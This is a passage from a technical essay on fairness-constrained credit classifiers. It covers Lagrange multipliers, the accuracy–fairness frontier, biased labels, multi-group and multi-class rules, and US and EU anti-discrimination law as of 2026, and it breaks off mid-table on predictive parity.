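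They also object more broadly that the cause of a gap can't be inferred from the gap alone. Their example is American higher education, where Black students are under-represented relative to white students because of well-documented discrimination, whereas Asian students are over-represented despite discrimination against them. Both gaps violate demographic parity, and a method that receives only the inputs, the group and the outcome would treat both as gaps to close. This objection also applies to group thresholds, but the incentive objection doesn't, because a single threshold for all women gives no woman a reason to change her field.

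Fazelpour and Lipton offer no data on whether applicants respond in this way. The response seems plausible for a choice of subfield, but much less so for inputs people can hardly change, such as country of origin.

A bank that cannot use A might reply that its only alternative to the blind correction is no correction. In the four-type example, the blind correction helps group 0 as a whole. The unconstrained rule approves 40% of the people in group 0 who would repay, while the blind rule with no gap approves 63% of them. The aware rule, which the bank cannot use, approves 83%.

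Results on the public datasets only partly support this reply. The blind method moved the ratio towards parity on three of the five datasets and away from it on the other two, although a better training method might have improved these results. The reply also does not resolve the objection of a T2 applicant in group 0, who would have received the loan if the bank had not intervened.

### The law in late 2026

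US discrimination law has two main concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Lipton and his co-authors summarise it as covering decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic and the intentional use of a proxy, such as a literacy test for voters. It therefore restricts group thresholds. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, which gives a lender a reason to limit the gap between groups.

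Since 2025 the US federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give it low priority. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, amended the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" and stated that the act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. It also prohibited lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which had been one lawful way to take the attribute into account openly. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), gives July 21 as the effective date and notes that the bureau had never taken this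 position before.

The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On October 29, two organisations sued to overturn the lending rule, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' side (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit. Employers are in a different position from lenders because Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and no agency can repeal it.

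The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the AI Act. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must limit re-use of the sensitive data, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

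The duty to delete is easier to meet for a developer who needs A only in training. It is harder to meet with group thresholds, which require each new applicant's attribute for as long as the system runs. The main obligations for high-risk systems have moved from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

In a 2022 data protection case (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that data that allow others to infer a person's sexual orientation are special-category data, even if they do not state it. By the same reasoning, a bank that estimates q(x) for ethnicity from applicants' names may be processing special-category data even if it never asks for their ethnicity. The court did not rule on whether using such an estimate to adjust a decision threshold is discrimination.

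The closest US doctrine is the part of disparate treatment law that covers proxies, and it depends on intent. A bank that calculates q(x) to move thresholds would find it hard to deny that it meant to consider group membership. If it instead trained a blind classifier under a gap constraint, it could argue that it only meant to limit a disparity, even if it ended up with the same rule.

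## Choosing the multiplier and measuring the cost in accuracy

A bank needs a value for λ whichever version of the rule it may lawfully use. A regulator or a manager sets the tolerance δ, which, together with the population of applicants, determines λ.

### The problem and its dual

For the blind bank in the four-type example, a classifier is just four numbers, f₁ to f₄, the probabilities of approving each type. With the contributions to error and gap calculated earlier, the bank minimises

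0.5025 − 0.15f₁ − 0.03f₂ + 0.025f₃ + 0.15f₄

subject to

−δ ≤ 0.30f₁ + 0.20f₂ − 0.30f₃ − 0.20f₄ ≤ δ,

with each f between 0 and 1. This is a linear programme of the kind that Menon and Williamson use.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem whose unknowns are prices on the constraints of the first. Here the upper limit on the gap has a price λ₊ and the lower limit a price λ₋, neither of them negative. The multiplier λ is the difference λ₊ − λ₋, so it can have either sign. The dual problem is to choose the λ that maximises

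D(λ) = min over f of [error(f) + λG(f)] − |λ|δ.

If a classifier is within the tolerance, λG(f) is at most |λ|δ, so D(λ) cannot exceed its error rate. Any λ therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate of every classifier that meets the tolerance. Strong duality guarantees that the highest of these bounds equals the lowest attainable error rate. For δ = 0.10:

| λ | Best decisions at this price | Gap | D(λ) |
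|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve T1, T2 | 0.50 | 0.3225 |
| 0.10 | Approve T1, T2, T3 | 0.20 | 0.3575 |
| 0.15 | Approve T1, T3 and any share of T2 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.3625 |
| 0.20 | Approve T1, T3 | 0 | 0.3575 |

The highest bound is 0.3625, at λ = 0.15. The bank attains it by approving half of the T2 applicants, so no classifier within this tolerance makes fewer mistakes.

At the optimum, the multiplier on a limit is positive only if the bank is exactly at that limit. This condition is called complementary slackness. If the unconstrained rule is already within tolerance, λ is zero. Otherwise the fair rule's gap is exactly δ in absolute value, because narrowing it further would reduce the bank's accuracy without being required by the constraint.

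### Searching for λ

Finding λ is easy because the gap never widens as λ rises. Let f be the best classifier at price λ and g the best at a higher price μ. Each does at least as well as the other at its own price:

error(f) + λG(f) ≤ error(g) + λG(g),

error(g) + μG(g) ≤ error(f) + μG(f).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the error rates gives (μ − λ)(G(g) − G(f)) ≤ 0, so G(g) is at most G(f). Zeng and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that the error rate never falls as λ moves away from zero.

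The bank can therefore find λ by bisection. Suppose the unconstrained rule favours group 1. The bank starts with a range that must contain λ and tries the midpoint. If the gap is still above δ, λ has to be higher, so the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end. Each try halves the range. (The pseudocode that both Zeng and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues print moves the wrong end, which contradicts the monotonicity result they rely on.)

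For aware classifiers, Sharma and colleagues derive an upper limit on λ from the point at which a group's threshold is so extreme that everyone in the group gets the same decision. By then the gap has closed or reversed. Under equal opportunity, their limit is the larger of P(A=1, Y=1) and P(A=0, Y=1). For demographic parity, they give the larger group's share as the limit, but the same argument supports using the smaller group's share, because that group's threshold reaches 0 or 1 first. With a 10% minority, the bank needs to search only up to 0.1 instead of 0.9.

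This argument fails for a blind bank, whose fairness weights can be close to zero. It can use the Neyman–Pearson inequality instead. Approving everybody and approving nobody both have a gap of zero, so if λ is the multiplier for tolerance δ,

λ ≤ (error of the better of these two − error of the unconstrained rule)/δ.

In the example with δ = 0.10, this is (0.4975 − 0.3225)/0.10 = 1.75. The bank starts with the range 0 to 1.75 and tries 0.875, 0.4375, 0.219, 0.109, 0.164, 0.137 and 0.1504, which narrows the range to about 0.1367 to 0.1504.

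Sharma and colleagues stop their search at the first λ that brings the gap within tolerance. Here that would be 0.4375, where the gap is zero and the error rate is 0.3775, 1.5 percentage points higher than necessary. Stopping there is fine for tracing a curve, which is their aim, but a bank that wants the best classifier for a given δ should keep searching.

### When the search cannot hit the tolerance

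If an applicant's score is continuous, so that the probability of being exactly on the threshold is zero at every λ, the gap changes smoothly with λ. Some λ then makes the gap exactly δ, and the bank needs no lottery. With discrete types the bank may need one, as it does in the example at δ = 0.10. Zeng and colleagues have a separate theorem for such cases. Without a lottery, the best the bank in the example could do is approve T1 and T3, which would raise the error rate from 0.3625 to 0.3775.

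The lottery never has to involve more than one type. A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where as many limits hold with equality as there are unknowns. If δ is positive, at most one of these can be a limit on the gap, so the others fix all but one of the approval probabilities at 0 or 1.

### The frontier between accuracy and fairness

The accuracy–fairness frontier is the lowest attainable error rate at each tolerance. In the example, it consists of straight lines joining the (gap, error rate) points (0.50, 0.3225), (0.20, 0.3475) and (0, 0.3775).

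| Tolerance | Lowest error rate | Slope, ignoring the sign | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 0.3225 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.50 down to 0.20 | Rises from 0.3225 to 0.3475 | 0.025/0.30 = 0.083 | 0.083 |
| From 0.20 down to 0 | Rises from 0.3475 to 0.3775 | 0.030/0.20 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

The slope matches λ in every row, so λ is the rate at which accuracy falls as the parity tolerance is tightened. Tightening the tolerance from 10% to 9% lowers accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, or 15 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. Tightening it from 30% to 29% adds about 8 mistakes per 10,000. The whole curve is lower for an aware bank.

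At the corners of the frontier, the optimal multiplier λ is not unique. For example, with a tolerance of exactly 0.20, any λ from 0.083 to 0.15 is optimal and corresponds to the same decisions.

The frontier is convex for any population, because the bank can choose at random between the best classifiers for two tolerances. Zeng and colleagues conclude that each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

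This conclusion depends on measuring the gap as a difference. Menon and Williamson warn that their convexity proof does not cover the ratio of approval rates, and the example shows that this matters. Approving T1, T2 and T3 gives a ratio of 0.65/0.85, or 76%. To reach 80%, the bank refuses 23% of T2 applicants and loses about 0.20 percentage points of accuracy for each point added to the ratio. From 80% to 100%, it loses only about 0.12 per point on average. So a bank that already satisfies the 80% rule may find that moving to full parity loses less accuracy per point than it expected.

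### What makes parity cheap or expensive

Menon and Williamson also work out which populations make a constraint costly. In terms of the error rate, their result is that the cost of a constraint is the average of

|2η(X) − 1| × (the probability that the fair rule reverses the unconstrained decision at X).

Full parity in the example reverses the decisions for T2 and T3, which raises the error from 0.3225 to 0.3775, an increase of (0.12 + 0.10)/4 = 0.055. When λ is positive, a decision can be reversed only if the outcome probability and the attribute posterior are both above their thresholds or both below. Parity reduces accuracy more when there are more such applicants and when the bank is surer about their outcomes.

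If 55% of T3 applicants repaid instead of 45%, the unconstrained error rate would still be 0.3225, because the bank could predict repayment in T3 as well as before. But full parity would raise the error rate by 0.030 instead of 0.055, because the bank would approve T3 applicants even without a constraint. Parity can therefore raise the error rate by quite different amounts in two populations where repayment is equally predictable.

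Menon and Williamson also prove that the fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy when δ is at or above the unconstrained rule's gap. The bank can calculate this gap in advance from η and q.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), a paper on causal methods for fairness, describes Menon and Williamson's result more pessimistically, as showing that full accuracy and full fairness are compatible only if the outcome is independent of the protected attribute. Menon and Williamson's condition for losing no accuracy does not require that independence. If 44% of T2 and 55% of T3 applicants in the example instead repay, in both groups, the unconstrained rule approves T1 and T3, which make up half of each group. Parity then causes no loss of accuracy, even though 56% of group 1 would repay and only 44% of group 0.

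Menon and Williamson illustrate alignment with a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above 0 has a positive outcome, and everyone with x above some number t is in group 1. At t = 0 the group and the outcome coincide, the demographic-parity gap is 1, and parity raises the error rate from zero to 50%. At t = 0.5 the gap is 0.67, and parity raises the error rate by 16.7 percentage points. The frontier is a straight line in both cases because the bank is certain of everyone's outcome, so each reversed decision adds the same amount of error. If the outcome probability instead rises gradually with x, the frontier curves, because the bank can start by reversing decisions where the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which adds little error.

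In some populations, removing the gap requires no loss of accuracy. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call a distribution "ideal" if the unconstrained aware rule has no gap however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. For equal opportunity and one normally distributed input, they prove that a distribution is ideal exactly when three quantities match across groups: the odds of repayment, the ratio of the spread among repayers to the spread among defaulters, and the distance between the averages of repayers and defaulters, in standard deviations. One group's incomes can still be higher overall, because an aware bank judges each applicant relative to their own group.

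### Estimating the frontier from soft labels

A real bank does not know η, so it cannot calculate its frontier exactly. Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier for aware classifiers from pairs, each containing a person's group and soft label (their probability of a positive outcome).

They split the list in two. They use one part to estimate each group's share and, for equal opportunity, each group's share of positive outcomes. These estimates give the two thresholds at a chosen λ. They then apply the thresholds to the soft labels cᵢ in the other part. The estimated error rate is the estimated P(Y=1) plus the average of 1 − 2cᵢ over everyone in that part, counting people below their threshold as zero. For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between the two groups' shares above their thresholds. For equal opportunity, they weight each person by cᵢ when computing these shares.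 Repeating this for different values of λ traces the curve, which starts at the Bayes error when λ = 0.

They prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but the guaranteed rate is slow. For an error rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, their bound asks for about 860,000 soft labels in the second part alone. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments used far less data:

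- Simulated data with 100 normally distributed inputs, 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples, for which they could calculate the soft labels exactly.
- CIFAR-10H, a set of images that about 50 people each labelled. The soft label is the share of people who chose a class. They used one division of the classes, such as animals and artefacts, as the outcome and another as the sensitive group, because no standard fairness dataset has soft labels.
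- Adult, the census data on income, with soft labels from a logistic regression.

Averaged over five runs, their curve was below those of three methods for training or adjusting fair classifiers (Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret) on all three datasets, and it varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, usually gave a lower curve still for demographic parity. Sharma and his co-authors explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which is not guaranteed to match the best attainable trade-off.

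The simulated data provide the strongest test because their soft labels are correct. A low curve on Adult is weaker evidence because the logistic regression that produces its soft labels may be overconfident. If it gives people a 90% chance of a positive outcome when only 70% of them have one, the estimated error rate for them is 10% when the real rate is 30%. An overconfident model would make the frontier look lower than it is, and every actual classifier would look worse by comparison.

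A classifier above its frontier can become fairer and more accurate at once, so an improvement in both does not refute the theory. New inputs can also improve both without refuting it, because they change η and q and so move the frontier itself. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessment, cites studies in which researchers improved both by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. Even without such gains, fairness constraints can reduce accuracy only slightly, as Celis and colleagues often found on Adult, German credit data and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending.

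### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Every error rate on the frontier measures disagreement with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased against one group, a classifier that corrects the bias will seem to make more mistakes. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* summarises work by Michael Wick and colleagues, who argue for this reason that the trade-off is a false notion when the test labels are as biased as the training labels. They simulated fair test labels and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together.

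The measured effect of a fairness constraint on accuracy can have the wrong sign. Suppose that in each of two equally large groups, half of the applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and half have a 20% chance. A faulty record system randomly records half of group 0's repaid loans as defaults. The recorded probabilities of repayment in group 0 are then 40% and 10%, so a bank that uses group membership and trusts the records refuses everyone in that group.

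| Rule | Error rate on the records | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: approve the better half of group 1 only | 22.5% | 35% |
| Equal opportunity: approve the better half of both groups | 27.5% | 20% |

Imposing equal opportunity lowers accuracy measured on the records by five percentage points, but it raises true accuracy by fifteen and gives the bank the best possible rule. It works here because the recorded repayers in group 0 are a random sample of the true ones, so the true positive rate is the same on the records as in reality. False positive rates on the records can differ from the true rates. The best rule's false positive rates on the records are 20% and 40%, so a bank that imposed equalized odds would reject it.

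Blum and Stangl prove a general version in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). Under their conditions, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased data while satisfying equal opportunity is the Bayes-optimal classifier for the true data. This holds when some positives in the disadvantaged group are mislabelled, missing from the data, or both. Demographic parity and equalized odds do not recover that classifier under such broad conditions. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result beyond Blum and Stangl's stylised population in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023).

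The conditions include limits on how noisy the labels are and on how small the other group is. In the example, if group 1 were less than a quarter of applicants, the way to equalise the recorded true positive rates that loses the least accuracy would be to refuse everybody. The true error rate would then be 50%, higher than with no constraint.

Biased labels can also distort the measured gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted the labels for one group of face photographs and compared how accurately a model outlined image regions in each group. When the corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Anyone who tuned λ on the corrupted labels would have relaxed the constraint even though the true gap had grown. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*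 (2025) flipped positive training labels in the disadvantaged group and found that this harmed fairness more than under-representation did, with a sizeable effect even when few labels were flipped.

One reply is that the frontier correctly measures the accuracy lost to a constraint for the outcome it uses, and that a bank using the wrong outcome should correct η instead of relying on λ. If the bank in the example knew that the system lost half of group 0's repayments, it could double that group's recorded probabilities and apply a single threshold of 1/2. It would then find the best rule without needing a fairness constraint, even if group 1 were small. A related reply applies to Wick's result, because simulating fair labels requires assuming what the unbiased outcomes would have been.

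The reply is persuasive when someone knows how the records went wrong, but often nobody does. The bank then cannot tell from its own data whether the five points in the table are accuracy lost to the fairness constraint or a sign that the constraint is correcting its records.

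## Several constraints, groups and classes

The bank has so far had one gap to limit. Equalized odds limits two, and a regulator concerned with both race and sex may limit more. As long as each gap is an average of f(X) times a fixed weight, plus perhaps a constant, the bank can put a separate price on each. It then approves when

2η(x) − 1 > λ₁w₁(x) + λ₂w₂(x) + …,

with one multiplier and one fairness weight per gap. The derivation for a single constraint carries over because f(x) still appears in only one place in the penalised total. If a gap is strictly within its tolerance at the optimum, its multiplier is zero and its weight drops out of the rule.

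### Equalized odds

Under equalized odds, both weights come from the joint posterior P(A, Y | X=x), the probabilities of the four combinations of group and outcome for someone with inputs x. Bayes' rule converts each group's true and false positive rates into averages over all applicants, and subtracting them gives

w₁(x) = P(A=1, Y=1 | X=x)/P(A=1, Y=1) − P(A=0, Y=1 | X=x)/P(A=0, Y=1),

w₀(x) = P(A=1, Y=0 | X=x)/P(A=1, Y=0) − P(A=0, Y=0 | X=x)/P(A=0, Y=0).

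The weight w₁ is the one for equal opportunity, and w₀ is its counterpart for people who would default. Adding the two probabilities with Y=1 gives η(x), so a model of the joint posterior provides every input to the rule.

Chen and colleagues divide each weight by the confidence of the unconstrained decision, which gives every applicant two bias scores, s₁ and s₀. The bank reverses the decision when

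λ₁s₁(x) + λ₀s₀(x) > 1.

If we plot applicants with the two scores as coordinates, a straight line separates the decisions that the bank reverses from those it keeps.

In the four-type example, assume again that both groups repay at the same rate within each type.

| Type | w₁ (true positive gap) | w₀ (false positive gap) |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| T2 | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| T3 | −1.43 | −0.96 |
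| T4 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

The unconstrained rule has a true positive gap of 0.48 and a false positive gap of 0.43, both in favour of group 1. At each tolerance below, the best rule approves all of T3 and none of T4.

| Tolerance | T1 approved | T2 approved | True positive gap | False positive gap | λ₁ | λ₀ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 68% | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.357 |
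| 0.02 | 100% | 24% | 0.020 | −0.017 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.370 |
| 0 | 89% | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0.489 | −0.125 | 0.382 |

As the tolerance falls to 0.02, the bank refuses more and more T2 applicants, and as it falls further, the bank approves some of them again. Approving T2 applicants affects the false positive gap about twice as much as the true positive gap, while the reverse holds for T1. If the bank equalised only the true positive rates, by refusing T2 applicants, it would overshoot on the false positive gap, and group 0's defaulters would get loans 6 percentage points more often than group 1's. To close both gaps, it has to restore some T2 approvals and refuse some T1 applicants instead. This is why λ₀ ends up negative, even though the unconstrained rule favours group 1 on both rates.

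Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulated data with two normally distributed inputs. They drew 500 points each from the positives in group 0 and the negatives in group 1, but 100 each from the other two combinations, so that outcome and group were correlated. They estimated the joint posterior with a four-class logistic regression and solved for the best reversals. The optimal rule reversed some decisions at a tolerance of 0.15 but not at 0.01.

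With a single constraint, two applicants cannot swap places, because a tighter tolerance only moves the cut-off down one ranking. With two constraints, they can, because the ranking depends on the ratio of λ₁ to λ₀, which changes with the tolerance. Chen and colleagues conclude that no unique score measures how fair a decision is. This is another reason not to read a bias score as the amount by which the bank wronged someone.

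Their theorem assumes that the two scores have a joint continuous distribution. This fails if the bank sees A, because both scores then depend only on η(x,a) within each group. Suppose equalized odds requires a pair of rates that is strictly inside group 1's ROC curve, so that the bank must predict worse for group 1 than it could. The multipliers are then

λ₁ = P(A=1, Y=1) and λ₀ = −P(A=1, Y=0).

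Substituting them makes the two sides of the rule equal for every member of group 1, whatever their chance of repaying. The rule therefore does not determine whom to approve in that group. As Hardt and colleagues found, the bank has to randomise between thresholds so that the group's rates match group 0's.

### More than two groups

Yang and colleagues number the groups 1 to M, write S for the applicant's group, and limit the difference between each group's rate and the whole population's. Each group gets a multiplier λₘ, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers. Their theorem is that the bank approves when

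η(x) > c + Σ b(y,m) · (λₘ − Λaₘ) · P(Y=y, S=m | X=x)/P(Y=y, S=m),

where the sum runs over both outcomes y and all groups m. The last factor is a normalised probability. It measures how over-represented the inputs x are among people with outcome y in group m. The fairness criterion determines only the coefficients:

| Criterion | aₘ | b(1,m) | b(0,m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(S=m) | P(Y=1 given S=m) | P(Y=0 given S=m) |
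| Equal opportunity | P(S=m given Y=1) | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | P(S=m given Y=0) | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy parity | P(S=m) | −P(Y=1 given S=m) | P(Y=0 given S=m) |

For demographic parity, the two outcomes in each group combine and the rule simplifies to

η(x) > c + Σ λₘ · (P(S=m | X=x)/P(S=m) − 1).

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants, with multipliers 0.04, 0 and −0.02. Based on their inputs, one applicant has a 20%, 30% and 50% probability of belonging to the three groups, respectively. Their threshold moves by 0.04 × (0.4 − 1) − 0.02 × (2.5 − 1) = −0.054, from 0.5 to 0.446. They gain because they are less likely than average to be in the first group and more likely than average to be in the third.

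One of the M multipliers is redundant. The population's approval rate is the weighted average of the groups' rates, so if all but one group match it exactly, the last must too. Adding c·P(S=m) to each λₘ, with the same c for every group, therefore doesn't change the thresholds. With two groups, only the single λ of the earlier sections remains.

Equalized odds needs two sets of multipliers, one for each rate, and the rule contains both corrections. (The formula that Yang and colleagues print for this case divides the false-positive term by P(Y=0, S=m) twice. Their general theorem divides once, which is correct.)

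A limit on each group's gap from the population rate is looser than the same limit on the gap between groups. With two equally large groups, it allows twice the gap between them. To limit every pairwise gap directly, the bank would need 45 constraints for ten groups. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, need only ten. They add a central rate as an unknown, require each group's rate to be within half the tolerance of it, and optimise it together with the classifier.

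### Accuracy parity

Yang and colleagues describe their result for accuracy parity as the first characterisation of the optimal rule under that criterion. An approval adds a mistake if the applicant defaults and removes one if they repay, so with two groups the fairness weight is

w(x) = q(x)(1−2η(x,1))/P(A=1) − (1−q(x))(1−2η(x,0))/P(A=0).

The gap also includes a constant, P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0), which is the gap in error rates if the bank refuses everyone. Refusing or approving everyone therefore no longer satisfies the constraint unless the groups repay at the same rate, although deciding by a fair coin flip still does.

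If the bank sees A and weights both kinds of mistake equally, the unconstrained rule already gives each group its lowest possible error rate. The bank can therefore achieve accuracy parity only by making more mistakes in the better-predicted group. In the formula, the weight within each group is proportional to 1−2η(x,a), which also determines the error rate, so the threshold stays at 1/2 until λ reaches the better-predicted group's share of applicants, when everyone in that group is tied.

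A blind bank may be able to lower one group's error rate by raising the other's. In the earlier example, types U and V each make up half of applicants and are evenly split between the groups. Members of group 1 repay at rates of 90% and 20%, and members of group 0 at 50% and 60%. The unconstrained blind rule approves only U and makes mistakes on 15% of group 1 and 55% of group 0. The most accurate way to equalise the error rates is to approve V too, which makes both 45%. Group 0's error rate falls by 10 points, and group 1's rises by 30. An aware bank starts with error rates of 15% for group 1 and 45% for group 0. It can't reduce group 0's rate, so it equalises the two by raising group 1's to 45%.

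### Intersecting groups

A bank that has to be fair with respect to race and sex can constrain each attribute separately or every combination of the two. Separate constraints can allow large disparities between combinations. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women are equally numerous, and the bank approves all Black men and all white women and nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, so both demographic-parity gaps are zero.

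Yang and colleagues' main theorem covers the intersectional version, in which S is the combination of attributes. Limiting the gap for every combination also limits it for each attribute, because the rate for women, say, is an average of the rates for Black and white women. The converse fails, as the example shows. They note that researchers often consider intersectional fairness the ideal for this reason.

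Their appendix gives the rule for separate constraints, which adds up one correction for each attribute. The number of multipliers is then the sum of the numbers of values, whereas for intersectional groups it is the product. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands:

| Version | Groups | Multipliers, demographic parity | Multipliers, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate constraints | 2 + 5 + 3 | 10 | 20 |
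| Intersectional constraints | 2 × 5 × 3 | 30 | 60 |

These counts include the redundant multipliers. Chen and colleagues count pairs of groups instead, so two binary attributes give two constraints under demographic parity and four under equalized odds.

Under demographic parity, separate constraints require the bank to know only the posterior for each attribute on its own, while intersectional constraints require a posterior for each of the thirty combinations, some of which may be rare. If a combination makes up 1% of applicants, its normalised probability can be as high as 100, so a small error in the posterior or the multiplier moves some thresholds a long way. At the same tolerance, the intersectional rule also can't be more accurate than the rule with separate constraints, since it has to satisfy those constraints as well.

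### More than two classes

Suppose the bank can refuse an applicant, offer a secured loan or offer an unsecured loan, and Y is the option that would suit the applicant. Xian and Zhao show that the optimal rule assigns each person to the class with the lowest sum of expected cost and "fairness cost", instead of using a single threshold. The fairness cost is a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group, with weights that depend on both the class and the group. The weights lower the fairness cost of a class for people who probably belong to a group that would otherwise receive it too rarely.

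For plain error, the expected loss of a class is one minus its probability. An applicant has probabilities of 0.40 for refusal, 0.35 for a secured loan and 0.25 for an unsecured loan, and a 70% chance of being in group 0. The groups are equally common, and group 0 has been getting too few secured loans. If the bank gives this gap a weight of 0.2, the fairness term for a secured loan for this applicant is −0.2 × (0.7/0.5 − 1) = −0.08. The total for a secured loan is 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57, less than the 0.60 for refusal, so the applicant gets the secured loan.

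With two classes, refusal costs η(x) and approval costs 1 − η(x) + λw(x), and choosing the lower of the two gives the usual threshold. With three or more, making secured loans cheaper for some people draws them out of both other classes and changes those rates as well, so the bank has to find all the multipliers together. Their number grows quickly, as Xian and Zhao's count of constraints shows:

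| Criterion | Constraints for G groups and K classes | G=4, K=2 | G=4, K=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | G(K−1) | 4 | 16 |
| Equal opportunity | G if K=2, otherwise GK | 4 | 20 |
| Equalized odds | GK(K−1) | 8 | 80 |

Equal opportunity with more than two classes means that each class has the same true positive rate in every group.

Xian and Zhao assume that the cheapest class is unique for almost everyone, and they perturb the costs slightly when it is not. The 2026 characterisation by Zhang and colleagues does without this assumption and needs only some classifier that satisfies the constraints exactly. They give each class a score. For demographic parity, the score of class j is

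P(Y=j | X=x) + Σ λ(j,a) · (1 − P(A=a | X=x)/P(A=a)),

where the sum runs over the groups a. Some optimal rule assigns everyone to their highest-scoring class, and randomises if several classes tie. For other criteria, the score is an average over groups, weighted by the attribute posterior, of outcome probabilities that the multipliers have adjusted.

Because this theorem does not give the probabilities to use in a tie, Zhang and colleagues solve a second problem that adds a small reward for randomness, of size τ, to the objective. Its closed-form solution gives each class a probability proportional to exp(score/τ). In the binary example with a demographic-parity tolerance of 0.10, T2 applicants are tied at λ = 0.15, and the bank uses this formula to approve half of them, which is the share it needs. People who are not close to a tie are hardly affected. With two classes and τ = 0.01, a score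 lead of 0.05 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%. The added randomness raises the error rate by at most τ times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, or 1.6 percentage points for five classes at this τ.

### Limits on a ratio

The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, limits a ratio of two averages. The ratio is not linear in f, but the limit becomes linear once the bank multiplies out the denominator. If group 1 has the higher rate, the requirement is

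0.8 · P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) ≤ 0,

and the fairness weight is 0.8q(x)/P(A=1) − (1−q(x))/P(A=0). The rule has the same form as before. A second inequality with the groups exchanged covers the case in which group 0 has the higher rate.

Unlike the weight for a difference, this one does not average zero over all applicants. In the four-type example it is 0.88 for T1, 0.52 for T2, −1.28 for T3 and −0.92 for T4, which averages −0.2. Approving everybody therefore satisfies the constraint with room to spare, since the rates are then equal and their ratio is 1.

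Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for any number of groups and all four of their criteria. The only change to the rule is that the floor on the ratio multiplies Λaₘ. Unlike the four-fifths rule, their ratio compares each group with the population instead of the group with the highest rate, and the same floor applies to refusals. Two equally large groups with approval rates of 40% and 60% meet a floor of 0.8 under this definition, since the population's rate is 50%. They fail the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.67.

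### Predictive parity

The predictive parity constraint is not linear in the classifier f, even after multiplying out the denominators. Each group's repayment rate has f in both its numerator and its denominator, so setting two rates equal gives products of unknowns. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) find in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that the optimal rule for a bank that sees A need not be a group threshold.

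They first give a condition under which all optimal rules are group thresholds. The condition is that, under the unconstrained rule, each group's approved applicants repay at a rate at least as high as the highest overall repayment rate of any group, counting approved and refused applicants together. This holds whenever no group's overall repayment rate exceeds the cost threshold c. For a lender with c = 0.8, it holds if at most 80% of each group would repay.

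The condition fails when a small group is much better qualified than the majority. In the following example, c = 1/2, and applicants are 90% group 1 and 10% group 0.

| Part of the group | Chance of repaying | Unconstrained rule | Best rule with predictive parity | Best group thresholds with predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of group 1 | 0.9 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 40% of group 1 | 0.6 | Approve | Approve | Approve a quarter |
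| 40% of group 1 | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50% of group 0 | 0.9 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 50% of group 0 | 0.7 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Repayment among approved, groups 1 and 0 | | 70%, 80% | 70%, 70% | 80%, 80% |
| Error rate | | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.308 |

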